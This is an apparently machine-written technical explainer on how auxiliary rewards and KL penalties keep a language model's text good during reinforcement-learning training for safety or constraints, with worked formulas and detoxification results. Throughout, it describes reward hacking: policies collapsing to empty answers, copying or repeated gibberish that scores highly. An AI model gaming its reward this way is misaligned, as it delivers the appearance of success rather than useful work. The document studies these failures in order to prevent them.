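# Auxiliary rewards that keep a language model's text good while it is trained for safety or constraints

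## How a language model is trained on a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on scores instead of worked examples. The model writes responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Developers use it to make models refuse dangerous requests, obey formatting rules or stay true to a source document. The score covers only what its designers put into it, so other qualities of the text can get worse while the score rises. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a prompt posed a maths problem about a flower shop and also asked for certain keywords. The trained model repeated the keywords over and over instead of answering the problem.

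One remedy is for developers to add auxiliary rewards, which are extra scores for qualities such as fluency or helpfulness, so that the text stays worth reading while the main score rises. How these rewards work depends on the training procedure.

### The training loop

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far, and it writes by sampling one token at a time from these probabilities. Before reinforcement learning starts, the model has learned from a large body of text and usually from examples of good answers. During reinforcement learning, it is called the *policy*, a probability distribution over whole responses to a prompt. Developers often keep a frozen copy from before this training, the *reference model*, to measure how much the policy has changed.

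One round of training then runs like this:

1. The training program draws a prompt from a fixed collection.
2. The policy writes several responses to it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the algorithm described below, used 64 per question; Pyatkin and colleagues used 16.
3. A scoring procedure gives each finished response a single number, the reward.
4. The program turns each reward into an *advantage*: how much better the response scored than expected.
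5. The program adjusts the policy's parameters. Tokens in a response with a positive advantage become more probable in that context, tokens in one with a negative advantage become less probable, and a zero advantage changes nothing.

The update can only raise or lower the probability of text that the policy itself produced. Training never shows the policy a correct response, so a kind of answer that never appears among the samples cannot receive a reward.

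Most versions of step 5 also limit how much the policy can change in one training step. The program compares each token's current probability with its probability when it was sampled. Once the ratio has moved past a set margin in the desired direction, the program stops pushing that token's probability further on the current batch. The limit applies to each step separately, so the policy can still change a lot over a thousand steps.

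### Where the score comes from

Three kinds of scorer do most of the work. A *reward model* is a separate trained network that scores responses, usually one that developers have fitted to human preferences. In an early example with GPT-2, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed hired labellers four continuations of the same passage and asked them to pick the best. They asked for a choice because labellers had trouble giving consistent absolute grades. If $b$ is the continuation a labeller picked for the text $x$, the reward model $r$ learns by maximising

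$$\log \frac{e^{r(x,\,y_b)}}{\sum_i e^{r(x,\,y_i)}}$$

which pushes the score of the chosen continuation above the scores of the other three. Adding ten points to all four scores leaves this expression unchanged, so the zero point of such a reward model is arbitrary. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs to have mean 0 and variance 1 on text from the original model. They needed about 5,000 comparisons to teach a style and 60,000 for summarisation.

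A *verifier* is a program that checks whether a response meets a stated rule and returns pass or fail. Pyatkin and colleagues use short Python functions that, for example, count how often a word occurs. A verifier takes little compute and its result is exact, but a word counter doesn't check whether the sentences around the word make sense.

An *LLM judge* is a language model that developers prompt to rate responses. It needs no preference data of its own, and developers can change what it rates by rewriting its instructions.

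Any of these can supply a primary or an auxiliary reward. The *primary reward* scores the objective the training is meant to achieve, such as safety, constraint satisfaction or faithfulness. An *auxiliary reward* is an added score for something the primary reward does not measure. Whether a reward is primary or auxiliary depends on the training run. For example, the same helpfulness reward model can supply the primary reward when a developer trains a general chat assistant and an auxiliary reward when the developer trains for harmlessness.

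### The objective

With a single reward, the standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\,\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, $x$ is a prompt from the collection $D$, and $y$ is the policy's response to it. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, so the first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The second term, called the *KL penalty*, is this divergence weighted by $\beta$, which is either fixed or adjusted during training. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point but leaves it less room to increase its reward.

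For a given prompt the divergence is itself an average over the policy's responses:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Suppose the policy gives probability 0.5 to a response that had probability 0.05 under the reference model. The ratio is 10 and its natural logarithm is about 2.3, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the response's reward falls by 0.23. A response that is equally likely under both models has no penalty. Because the average is taken over responses sampled from the policy, the largest penalties fall on text that is likely under the policy but unlikely under the reference model, as Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

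The KL penalty sometimes serves the same purpose as an auxiliary reward. Ziegler and colleagues asked their labellers to judge only style, and relied on the penalty to keep the continuations coherent and on topic, although it measures neither.

Lambert describes a KL penalty as the most popular safeguard of its kind in training on human preferences as of 2026, but two recent recipes for mathematical reasoning, *AgentMath* (2025) and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), leave it out. *AgentMath* does so to let the policy explore more widely. Omitting the penalty sets $\beta = 0$, which removes the second term of the formula, so training relies on $r$ alone to distinguish good text from bad.

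### From scores to advantages

Step 4 of the loop needs an idea of what score to expect. The older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an additional network to predict it, often as large as the policy itself. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method from *DeepSeekMath*, does without that network and compares several responses to the same prompt. For $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

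$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, the typical distance of a reward from the group's mean.

In an invented example, a prompt poses a maths problem and adds four format rules, and a verifier gives a response one point for each rule it obeys. The policy writes four responses, whose rewards have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{(4+0+1+1)/4} \approx 1.22$.

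| Response | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: required words only, no solution | 4 | +2 | +1.63 |
| B: correct solution, breaks two rules | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C: correct solution, breaks three rules | 1 | −1 | −0.82 |
| D: wrong solution, breaks three rules | 1 | −1 | −0.82 |

Training pushes the policy towards response A and equally away from responses C and D, because the verifier does not check the maths. GRPO with one score per response gives every token in a response the same advantage, so the correct algebra in C becomes less likely along with the formatting mistakes.

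Multiplying all four rewards by ten doesn't change the result, because the numerator and the standard deviation both grow tenfold. If all the responses get the same reward, the numerator is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, however good or bad the responses are. The denominator is also zero in that case, so implementations need a safeguard. *OR Else* (2026) sets a minimum for the standard deviation, while *AgentMath* adds a small constant to it. Dividing by $G-1$ instead of $G$ inside the square root of the standard deviation changes the result slightly, from the 1.63 above to 1.41.

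The division also gives more weight to rare outcomes. With a pass-or-fail reward and 16 responses, a single pass gets an advantage of about 3.9, while if eight responses pass, each gets exactly 1. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division because it gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all responses score the same. Dropping it weakens the signal from hard prompts where only one attempt succeeded, and the model may have the most to learn from those prompts.

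### Measuring whether the text is still good

A rising reward does not show whether the text has kept the qualities that the reward leaves out, so researchers need to measure those separately. No single measure catches all of Lambert's examples of training gone wrong, which include repeated text, sudden switches of language, too many special characters, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but reaches a badly wrong answer.

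*Perplexity* is the cheapest check on fluency. A second language model, one that took no part in the training, reads the response and assigns a probability $p$ to each of its $T$ tokens given what came before:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

If every token had probability 1/20, the perplexity would be 20, as though the second model were choosing among twenty equally likely tokens at each step. Scrambled text has high perplexity. Low perplexity means the text is predictable, but predictable text can be dull or repetitive. Once a phrase has occurred a few times, a language model gives its next occurrence a high probability. For example, 40 tokens of ordinary prose at probability 0.05 each have a perplexity of 20. If the last 30 are replaced with repeats of the first 10, at probability 0.9 each, the perplexity drops to about 2.3, even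 though the text is worse. Stock refusals and fluent falsehoods also get low perplexity because they are predictable. Perplexity also depends on which model computes it, so figures from different models are not comparable.

Counting repeated phrases covers part of that gap. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words, and *distinct-n* is the number of different n-grams in a text divided by the total number. A response that cycles through the same six words a hundred times has a distinct-1 of 6/600, or 0.01. A *repetition rate* is the share of n-grams that have already occurred in the text. Neither measure accounts for meaning, so a random string of dictionary words gets a nearly perfect distinct-n, and a response that makes one point five times in different words counts as varied. Length also distorts both measures, since common words recur in any long text and a longer answer therefore scores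 worse than a short one of the same quality. If a policy gives every prompt the same varied paragraph, the repetition shows up only when n-grams are counted across responses instead of within them.

*Judge ratings* get closer to what readers care about. Pyatkin and colleagues removed the format constraint from each prompt and had GPT-4.1 score how well the response answered what remained, which separates answer quality from compliance with the constraint. The judge's own preferences can distort these ratings. Lambert's list of typical results of over-optimising a score includes verbose, confident-sounding responses that rate well without being more helpful, and there is little reason to expect a prompted judge to avoid this problem. A judge also cannot reliably mark down a factual error if it lacks the fact.

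A *pairwise win rate* is the share of prompts on which a judge or a person prefers one model's response to another's. Choosing between two responses is easier than grading one, but the result depends on what the model is compared with. Labellers in the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues preferred the trained summarisers to human-written summaries, but did not prefer them to a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article. A win rate also doesn't measure absolute quality, since two models that have both collapsed can each win half of their comparisons. The order in which the responses are shown may also affect the choice, so Ziegler and colleagues randomised it.

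Human ratings are usually treated as the final measure of text quality, but they are noisy. In one study, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time on four-way comparisons, where guessing gives 25% agreement. They agreed with their hired labellers only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on one of the summarisation tasks. Raters under time pressure also take shortcuts. The trained summarisation models copied whole sentences from the source, and one explanation the researchers offer is that some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

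Any of these judgements loses much of its value once it has also served as the training reward. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of labellers whose choices trained it, since a good result may show only that the model has fitted those labellers' habits. They published samples of the models' text next to the win rates so that readers could judge it themselves. The same caution applies when an LLM judge supplies both an auxiliary reward during training and the quality score afterwards.

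## Why a single reward degrades text, and what a KL penalty can do

Training on a single reward damages text when a poor response scores higher than the good ones. A KL penalty limits the damage by penalizing responses that the reference model would rarely have written. How much this helps depends on how much higher the poor response scores, on the penalty weight $\beta$, and on how likely the poor response was before training, and an exact formula connects these three quantities.

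### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the objective is to choose probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximise

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Since $r(y) = \beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

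The terms in the denominator don't add up to 1, so they are not yet a probability distribution. Dividing each of them by their total, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, gives one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

$Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. Ziegler and colleagues used this result to estimate how much reward an ideal policy could earn, by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by $e^{r/\beta}$.

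$Z$ cancels in a comparison of two responses $a$ and $b$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

If the two rewards are equal, the odds don't change. A fluent answer that was a thousand times more likely than a garbled one stays that way, even though the reward doesn't measure fluency. At the exact optimum, poor text can become more likely relative to good text only if its reward is higher. The effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the reward, since a reward gap of 0.4 at $\beta = 0.1$ changes the odds as much as a gap of 4 at $\beta = 1$.

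In an invented example, a prompt has two possible responses. A full answer has reference probability 0.999 and earns a reward of 0.6 because it breaks some of the prompt's rules. An empty answer has reference probability 0.001 and earns a reward of 1 because the verifier finds no broken rules. The rewards differ by 0.4, so the odds of the empty answer grow by a factor of $e^{0.4/\beta}$.

| $\beta$ | Growth in odds | Empty answer's share | Average reward | KL divergence |
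|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55 | 5% | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| 0.05 | 2,981 | 75% | 0.90 | 4.6 |
| 0.02 | 485 million | nearly 100% | 1.00 | 6.9 |

Halving $\beta$ squares the growth factor, so a modest change in $\beta$ is enough to turn a policy that is nearly always useful into one that is mostly useless. The average reward improves with each row of the table, so a developer who watched only that number would think the policy was getting better even as its text became less useful.

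If we add an auxiliary reward for quality with a weight of 0.5, and the quality scorer gives the full answer 0.9 and the empty one 0.1, both totals become 1.05 ($0.6 + 0.45$ for the full answer and $1 + 0.05$ for the empty one). The empty answer's share then returns to 0.1% at every value of $\beta$. Half that weight would shrink the gap in total reward from 0.4 to 0.2, which for these two responses is equivalent to doubling $\beta$.

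The result depends on the quality scorer being right. If it gave 0.6 to a padded response that met every rule but contained no answer, that response's total reward would be 1.30, which is 0.25 more than the full answer's. If that response replaced the empty answer, its share would reach 13% at $\beta = 0.05$.

### How much a collapse costs

The last column of the table is in nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. A policy that always gives the same response $y$ has a divergence of $-\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, so one that always gives the empty answer has a divergence of $-\log 0.001 \approx 6.9$ nats.

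The KL penalty depends strongly on length. If the reference model gives each token of a 20-token continuation a probability of 1/20, a model that always writes that continuation has a KL divergence of about 60 nats from the reference. A model that always gives an empty answer or a stock refusal gets a far smaller penalty, because these responses are short and the reference model already writes them occasionally. The penalty is therefore weakest against some of the collapses that safety training makes likely.

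*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) uses the effect of length to argue for the penalty. Its training method has no answer key and rewards a response for agreeing with the majority of the sampled answers, so a policy could score well by always giving the same answer. The method applies updates and the penalty only to the reasoning before the final answer. The paper proves that the KL penalty on collapsed reasoning then grows at least linearly with its length, assuming that the collapsed text differs from the reference model's typical output by at least a fixed amount at a constant fraction of positions. A repeating loop may not meet that condition, since after a few rounds the reference model also assigns a high probability to the loop continuing.

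Some developers set a target for the divergence instead of a fixed $\beta$. Ziegler and colleagues did so because runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different divergences. After each batch, their program raised $\beta$ by up to 2% if the divergence was above the target and lowered it by up to 2% if it was below. Their target was 10 nats for a task that rewarded cheerful continuations and 6 nats for one that rewarded vivid description. A target makes runs comparable, but it doesn't reliably limit damage. In the invented example, the divergence stays below 10 nats even when the model collapses completely, so a controller with that target would keep lowering $\beta$ as the empty answer became more frequent.

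With a KL penalty, $\pi^*$ gives every response a nonzero probability if the reference model does, but that probability can be too small for a good response to appear often in training. Theoretical papers sometimes present the penalty as a guarantee against collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), for example, concludes from the nonzero probabilities that the policy cannot collapse to a narrow set of outputs. At $\beta = 0.02$, however, the full answer in the example has a probability of about 2 in a million, so with 16 samples per prompt it would turn up about once in 30,000 groups. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which models training with a verifier that makes mistakes, states the limit explicitly. In its model, the probability of bad answers can reach 1 without a penalty. Any positive $\beta$ keeps that probability below 1, but it can end up arbitrarily close to 1 as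 $\beta$ shrinks.

The direction of the divergence matters as well. The standard penalty averages over text from the policy, while a *forward* KL penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, averages over text from the reference model and so punishes the policy for abandoning what the reference model used to write. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the optimum for this version, treating each kind of solution as one strategy. If the best-scoring strategy $o$ beats every other by at least $\Delta$, all the others together keep at most

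$$\frac{\beta\,\big(1-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o)\big)}{\Delta}$$

of the probability. Applied to the two invented answers, the forward penalty leaves the empty answer with 75% at $\beta = 0.1$, 88% at 0.05 and 95% at 0.02. With the standard penalty the shares were 5%, 75% and nearly 100%. The forward version gives way sooner at the same $\beta$, but the full answer's share then falls only in proportion to $\beta$ instead of exponentially. At the lowest setting the full answer still appears once in 20 samples, often enough for an auxiliary reward to find it and reinforce it. Neither direction prevents the collapse if the reward gap is large compared with $\beta$.

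### Why a poor response scores higher

Many rules are easier to obey by writing less. An empty answer contains no forbidden words, exceeds no length limit and makes no unsupported claims. If every rule is worth one point and most rules are prohibitions, an empty answer earns most of the points. Harmlessness works the same way, because a refusal is never harmful, while a detailed answer to a borderline question risks a low score.

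Copying is a similar shortcut when the reward is for accuracy. The labellers for Ziegler and colleagues' summarisers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none to penalise copying. The trained model's copying rate on news articles was 98%, even with a fixed KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$. The penalty did little to prevent copying, probably because the untrained model already copied some of the time. The researchers judged 29 of 30 of the trained model's news summaries accurate, against 6 of 30 for the untrained model. What the reference model already does strongly affects which shortcuts incur little penalty. When training started from a model that had first learned from human-written summaries, the copying rate was 30%, and 20 of 30 summaries were accurate.

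Even rare scoring errors can also give bad text an advantage. Suppose one response in a million from the reference model is gibberish that the reward model mistakenly scores 1 point above the other responses. At $\beta = 0.05$, the odds of that gibberish grow by a factor of $e^{20}$, or 485 million, and it takes more than 99% of the probability. This would happen even if gibberish scored terribly on average, because the exponential favours the few highest scores. One reason Ziegler and colleagues give for their penalty is that it keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is valid.

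### What the training procedure adds

The formula describes the end point of perfect optimisation, and real training takes a different route. In the simplest case, in which each response has its own adjustable score $z_y$ and the probabilities are the softmax of these scores, the slope of the expected reward is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_y}\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \mathbb{E}[r]\big)$$

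The factor $\pi(y)$ appears because the policy can only learn from what it samples. Suppose responses A and B both have a reward of 1 and probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and response C has a reward of 0 and a probability of 0.1. The expected reward is 0.9, so A's slope is 0.06 and B's is 0.03. A therefore becomes more likely relative to B, even though their rewards are equal. Over many steps, this reduces variety among equally good responses. The exact optimum under a KL penalty does not have this effect.

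*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this loss of variety to the expected-reward objective. According to the paper, a KL penalty only counteracts the pressure, and needs careful tuning to do so. Its remedy is to divide each reward by the outcome's current probability, which leads to a policy whose probabilities are proportional to the rewards. This would preserve variety among good answers, but it offers little protection from a reward that favours a bad one. In the two-answer example, the empty answer would have a probability of $1/1.6$, or about 63%.

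A model may also be unable to represent the ideal policy. With a pass-or-fail reward, the formula implies that all valid texts keep their relative odds, so variety should survive. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested KL-penalised training on bigram models, which choose each token based only on the one before. With eight random starting models, the share of valid output approached 1 while entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability, fell towards 0. The bigram model closest to the study's target distribution, by one standard measure, produced valid text only 43% of the time. A bigram model can't cover the valid texts without also producing many invalid ones, so it gets a high score by concentrating on a few valid strings. Modern language models are far more flexible, and the experiment does not show how much of the effect remains in them.

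Training also usually stops well before the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues compared their policies with the estimated optimum and found a significant gap after 2 million sampled continuations, though longer training closed most of it. Stopping early therefore limits the damage somewhat, but text that looks good at 1,000 steps may have degraded by 10,000, even if no setting changes.

### Early evidence, 2017 to 2019

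Researchers saw these failures before large chat models existed. In 2017, Romain Paulus and colleagues trained summarisers to maximise ROUGE, a score for word overlap with a human-written summary. Ziegler and colleagues quote the Paulus team's conclusion that optimising a single metric like this can harm the model's quality.

*Discourse-Aware Neural Rewards for Coherent Text Generation* (Bosselut, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2018) trained a small network to write recipes from a title and a list of ingredients. The reward came from a second network, the "teacher", which had learned how sentences follow one another in real recipes. It gave a high score if the generated recipe resembled the real one more than it resembled the real one with its sentences in reverse order. Trained on this reward alone, the model soon learned to write simple texts that scored well. Given the title "Chili Grits"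 and seven ingredients, it wrote only "Here." as the complete recipe.

Their remedy was a *mixed likelihood loss*, which combines reinforcement learning with ordinary training on human text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{mix}} = \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rl}} + (1-\gamma)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{mle}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rl}}$ falls as the policy's reward rises, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{mle}}$ is the negative log-probability that the policy assigns to the human-written recipe. The best models had $\gamma = 0.97$, which gives the likelihood term a weight of only 0.03. But each term's influence also depends on how it scales the log-probabilities. $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rl}}$ multiplies each one by the difference in reward between a sampled recipe and the policy's greedy recipe, which uses the most likely word at each step. This difference is close to zero when the two recipes have similar rewards,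 whereas $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{mle}}$ counts every token's log-probability in full.

Bosselut and colleagues also trained models on standard overlap scores, with and without the likelihood term. One of these scores was BLEU-4, which counts matching runs of up to four words. A model trained only on human recipes scored 4.74. Further training on BLEU-4 alone ($\gamma = 1$) lowered the score to 1.38, while training that kept the likelihood term ($\gamma = 0.99$) raised it to 5.42. Since training on BLEU-4 alone had started from a better-scoring policy, the drop was a failure of optimisation rather than an exploit of the reward. The researchers attribute it to a loss of fluency.

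The same comparison suggests that a very small likelihood term can be enough. The ROUGE setting of Paulus and colleagues, with $\gamma = 0.9984$, gave a ROUGE score of 29.10 on recipes, slightly above the 28.86 of the model trained only on human recipes, without reinforcement learning. Bosselut and colleagues say this setting also harms fluency, though all three of its word-level overlap scores were higher than that model's.

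Unlike a reward, a mixed likelihood loss can train the policy on good text that the policy no longer generates, so it can restore a kind of answer that has disappeared from the samples. However, it needs human examples for the prompts in question, and it pulls the policy towards their style, including any faults the reward was supposed to correct.

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained a larger model, GPT-2, to continue passages from novels, using a reward from a classifier that recognised positive product reviews. Without a KL penalty, the policy continued three different passages with the same string of words, which included "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated this output 99.97% positive.

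They also tried an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability over many outputs. The output varied a little more and was still gibberish. An identity that *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* uses in its proof helps to explain the result:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

Here $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy, and the remaining term is the average log-probability of its text under the reference model. A KL penalty therefore combines an entropy bonus with a bonus for text that is likely under the reference model. Since the entropy bonus alone failed, the likelihood bonus must have been essential to keeping the text readable.

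### Detoxification experiments

Removing toxic language from GPT-2 became a standard test of this kind of training, and it provides the clearest early measurements of both a safety reward and text quality. Most of the studies use prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings from the web, and measure toxicity with Perspective, a Google classifier that rates text from 0 to 1. They sample 4 to 25 continuations per prompt, depending on the study, then take the highest toxicity score for each prompt and report the average. Drawing more samples makes a highly toxic one more likely, so the figures are comparable only within a study.

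Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on a reward from their own toxicity classifier. They started with $\beta = 0.1$ and adjusted it to bring the KL divergence towards 18 nats. At that target, continuations of up to 20 tokens average at least 0.9 nats per token, so a typical token is about two and a half times as likely under the policy as under the original model.

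On 2,000 toxic prompts, the average toxicity of the worst of 20 continuations fell from 0.642 to 0.174, and the chance of at least one toxic continuation fell from 70% to 4%. Perspective, which scored the toxicity, was not part of the training reward, which makes the result more convincing. On a separate set of prompts about social groups, perplexity stayed within about 10% of the original model's for six of the seven groups, and fell for some of them. For prompts about religion it rose from 71 to 95, so an acceptable average can hide worse text on one subject.

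When Faal and colleagues removed the penalty, the policy wrote continuations such as "Recomm Recomm Recomm" and "with the relationship with the relationship". They reported five examples and no scores, so the comparison shows what kind of damage occurred but not how often.

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) got a different result with another training method. Quark samples continuations, sorts them by reward into five equal groups and labels each group. The model then learns, by ordinary likelihood training, to write text that fits each label. At test time it receives the label of the best group. The experiments used the larger GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, Perspective as the reward, and $\beta = 0.05$.

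The experiments compared three versions of the KL penalty, including an exact and an approximate one. The exact version compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token. The approximate version, which is common in PPO training, uses only the token that the policy sampled, so it takes less computation but is noisier. In a separate test, the model learned only from the best group.

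| Training | Average worst toxicity | Chance of a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No KL penalty | 0.192 | 3.1% | 13.29 | 0.79 |
| Approximate KL penalty | 0.194 | 3.8% | 13.86 | 0.80 |
| Exact KL penalty | 0.194 | 3.5% | 12.72 | 0.79 |
| Best group only | 0.115 | 1.4% | 21.92 | 0.43 |

Removing the penalty barely changed anything, and the approximate penalty did slightly worse than none on both toxicity and perplexity. Lu and colleagues attribute this to noise in the estimate. The differences among the first three rows are small and have no error bars, so the ranking may change if the experiment is repeated. Learning from the best group alone, shown in the last row, had a much larger effect. It cut toxicity by a further 40%, but raised perplexity by more than 70% and nearly halved the variety of word pairs.

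A likely explanation is that training on all five groups already keeps the model fairly close to the original, as a KL penalty would. The model keeps training on the full range of its own text, and no update lowers a response's probability for scoring badly. The result therefore doesn't show that a KL penalty is unnecessary in PPO or GRPO, which do lower the probability of low-scoring responses.

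*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) kept the KL penalty and changed when the reward arrived. One version of its PPO training gave a single reward at the end of the continuation, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole continuation. The other gave a reward after every sentence, equal to the fall in the toxicity score since the previous sentence. Both versions again used the larger GPT-2, with continuations of up to 48 tokens, and the results are averages of three runs.

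| Model | Average worst toxicity | Perplexity | Distinct-2 | Distinct-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 0.192 | 9.58 | 0.947 | 0.931 |
| One reward at the end | 0.130 | 11.75 | 0.943 | 0.926 |
| A reward after each sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 | 0.949 | 0.932 |

The sentence-level version removed nearly twice as much toxicity and barely changed perplexity. Two older methods, GeDi and DExperts, which steer the model while it writes instead of retraining it, reduced toxicity to 0.154 and 0.136, with perplexities above 22.

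The sentence-level and whole-text rewards are nearly the same quantity. The sentence rewards add up to the toxicity score at the start minus the score at the end, which differs from the whole-text reward only by a constant. If training does not discount later rewards, both versions have the same optimal policy under the KL formula. The loss of fluency in the whole-text version must then come from the training procedure. A single score at the end does little to show which sentence was toxic, so the updates also change harmless sentences. The sentence-level reward directs the updates to the toxic ones. Wu and colleagues also found that toxicity fell faster with the sentence-level reward, though it required more calls to the classifier.

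All three studies used GPT-2 models and short continuations, and measured quality mainly by perplexity and n-gram variety. Neither measure would reveal that a model had become bland or evasive. Lu and colleagues also asked people to compare outputs, and the raters more often found Quark's text more fluent and on topic than the original model's. But continuing a sentence gives a model little opportunity to refuse, and refusal is the main way safety training makes a modern assistant less useful.

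### Why the penalty cannot select the right change

A KL penalty does not distinguish changes that improve on the reference model from changes that make it worse. Adding a third response to the invented example shows this. The ordinary full answer still has reference probability 0.998 and a reward of 0.6, while the empty answer has probability 0.001 and a reward of 1. The new response is a full answer that also obeys every rule. It has the same probability and reward as the empty answer, so the penalty does not favor it over the empty one.

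| Setting | Ordinary answer | Full answer that obeys every rule | Empty answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| $\beta = 0.05$ | 14% | 43% | 43% |
| $\beta = 0.05$ with the quality reward | 25% | 75% | 0.03% |

The best answer and the worst one have equal rewards and equal reference probabilities, so no value of $\beta$ can separate them. A penalty strong enough to suppress the worst answer also suppresses the best one. Adding the earlier quality reward, with a weight of 0.5 and a score of 0.9 for each full answer, separates them. The developer can then keep $\beta$ low enough for the policy to learn the intended behaviour.

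Experiments show the same trade-off. Lu and colleagues found that raising $\beta$ lowered the perplexity of Quark's text and slightly increased its toxicity. Ziegler and colleagues found that policies further from the reference model earned more reward and wrote less natural text.

Text can sound natural and still have unacceptable content, as an accident in the work of Ziegler and colleagues shows. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, and the same bug altered the KL term in a way that still kept the model close to natural language. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the policy learned to produce only that, in coherent prose, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

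The mathematics recipes *AgentMath* and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* omit the KL penalty. Without it, all policies that always earn the top reward score equally well on the objective. A clear solution and an unreadable one with the same correct result therefore score the same, and which one the model learns to write depends on the starting model and the path of training. Omitting the penalty is less risky in mathematics than in training for harmlessness alone. An empty response to a mathematics problem earns nothing because it lacks the right answer, but it earns the full reward if harmlessness is all that is rewarded.

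## Rewards for fluency, coherence and engagingness

An auxiliary reward has to measure the quality of the text, whereas a KL penalty keeps the policy close to the text it wrote before training, whether or not that text was good. Developers usually measure fluency with a second language model's probabilities, coherence with classifiers or likelihoods, and engagingness with human ratings or user behaviour. These measures are all proxies, and a policy can often raise them without writing better.

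### Fluency

Most fluency rewards use a second, frozen language model $q$ to read the policy's text. The simplest kind gives each token a reward equal to its probability under $q$:

$$r_{\mathrm{flu}}(y_t) = q(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Upadhyay, Sudhakar and Maheswaran (2022), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Controlled Text Generation*, used this reward for style transfer, which means rewriting a sentence in another style, such as turning a negative review into a positive one. Each token earned

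$$r_t = 2.0\,r_{\mathrm{style}} + 1.0\,r_{\mathrm{content}} + 0.5\,r_{\mathrm{flu}}$$

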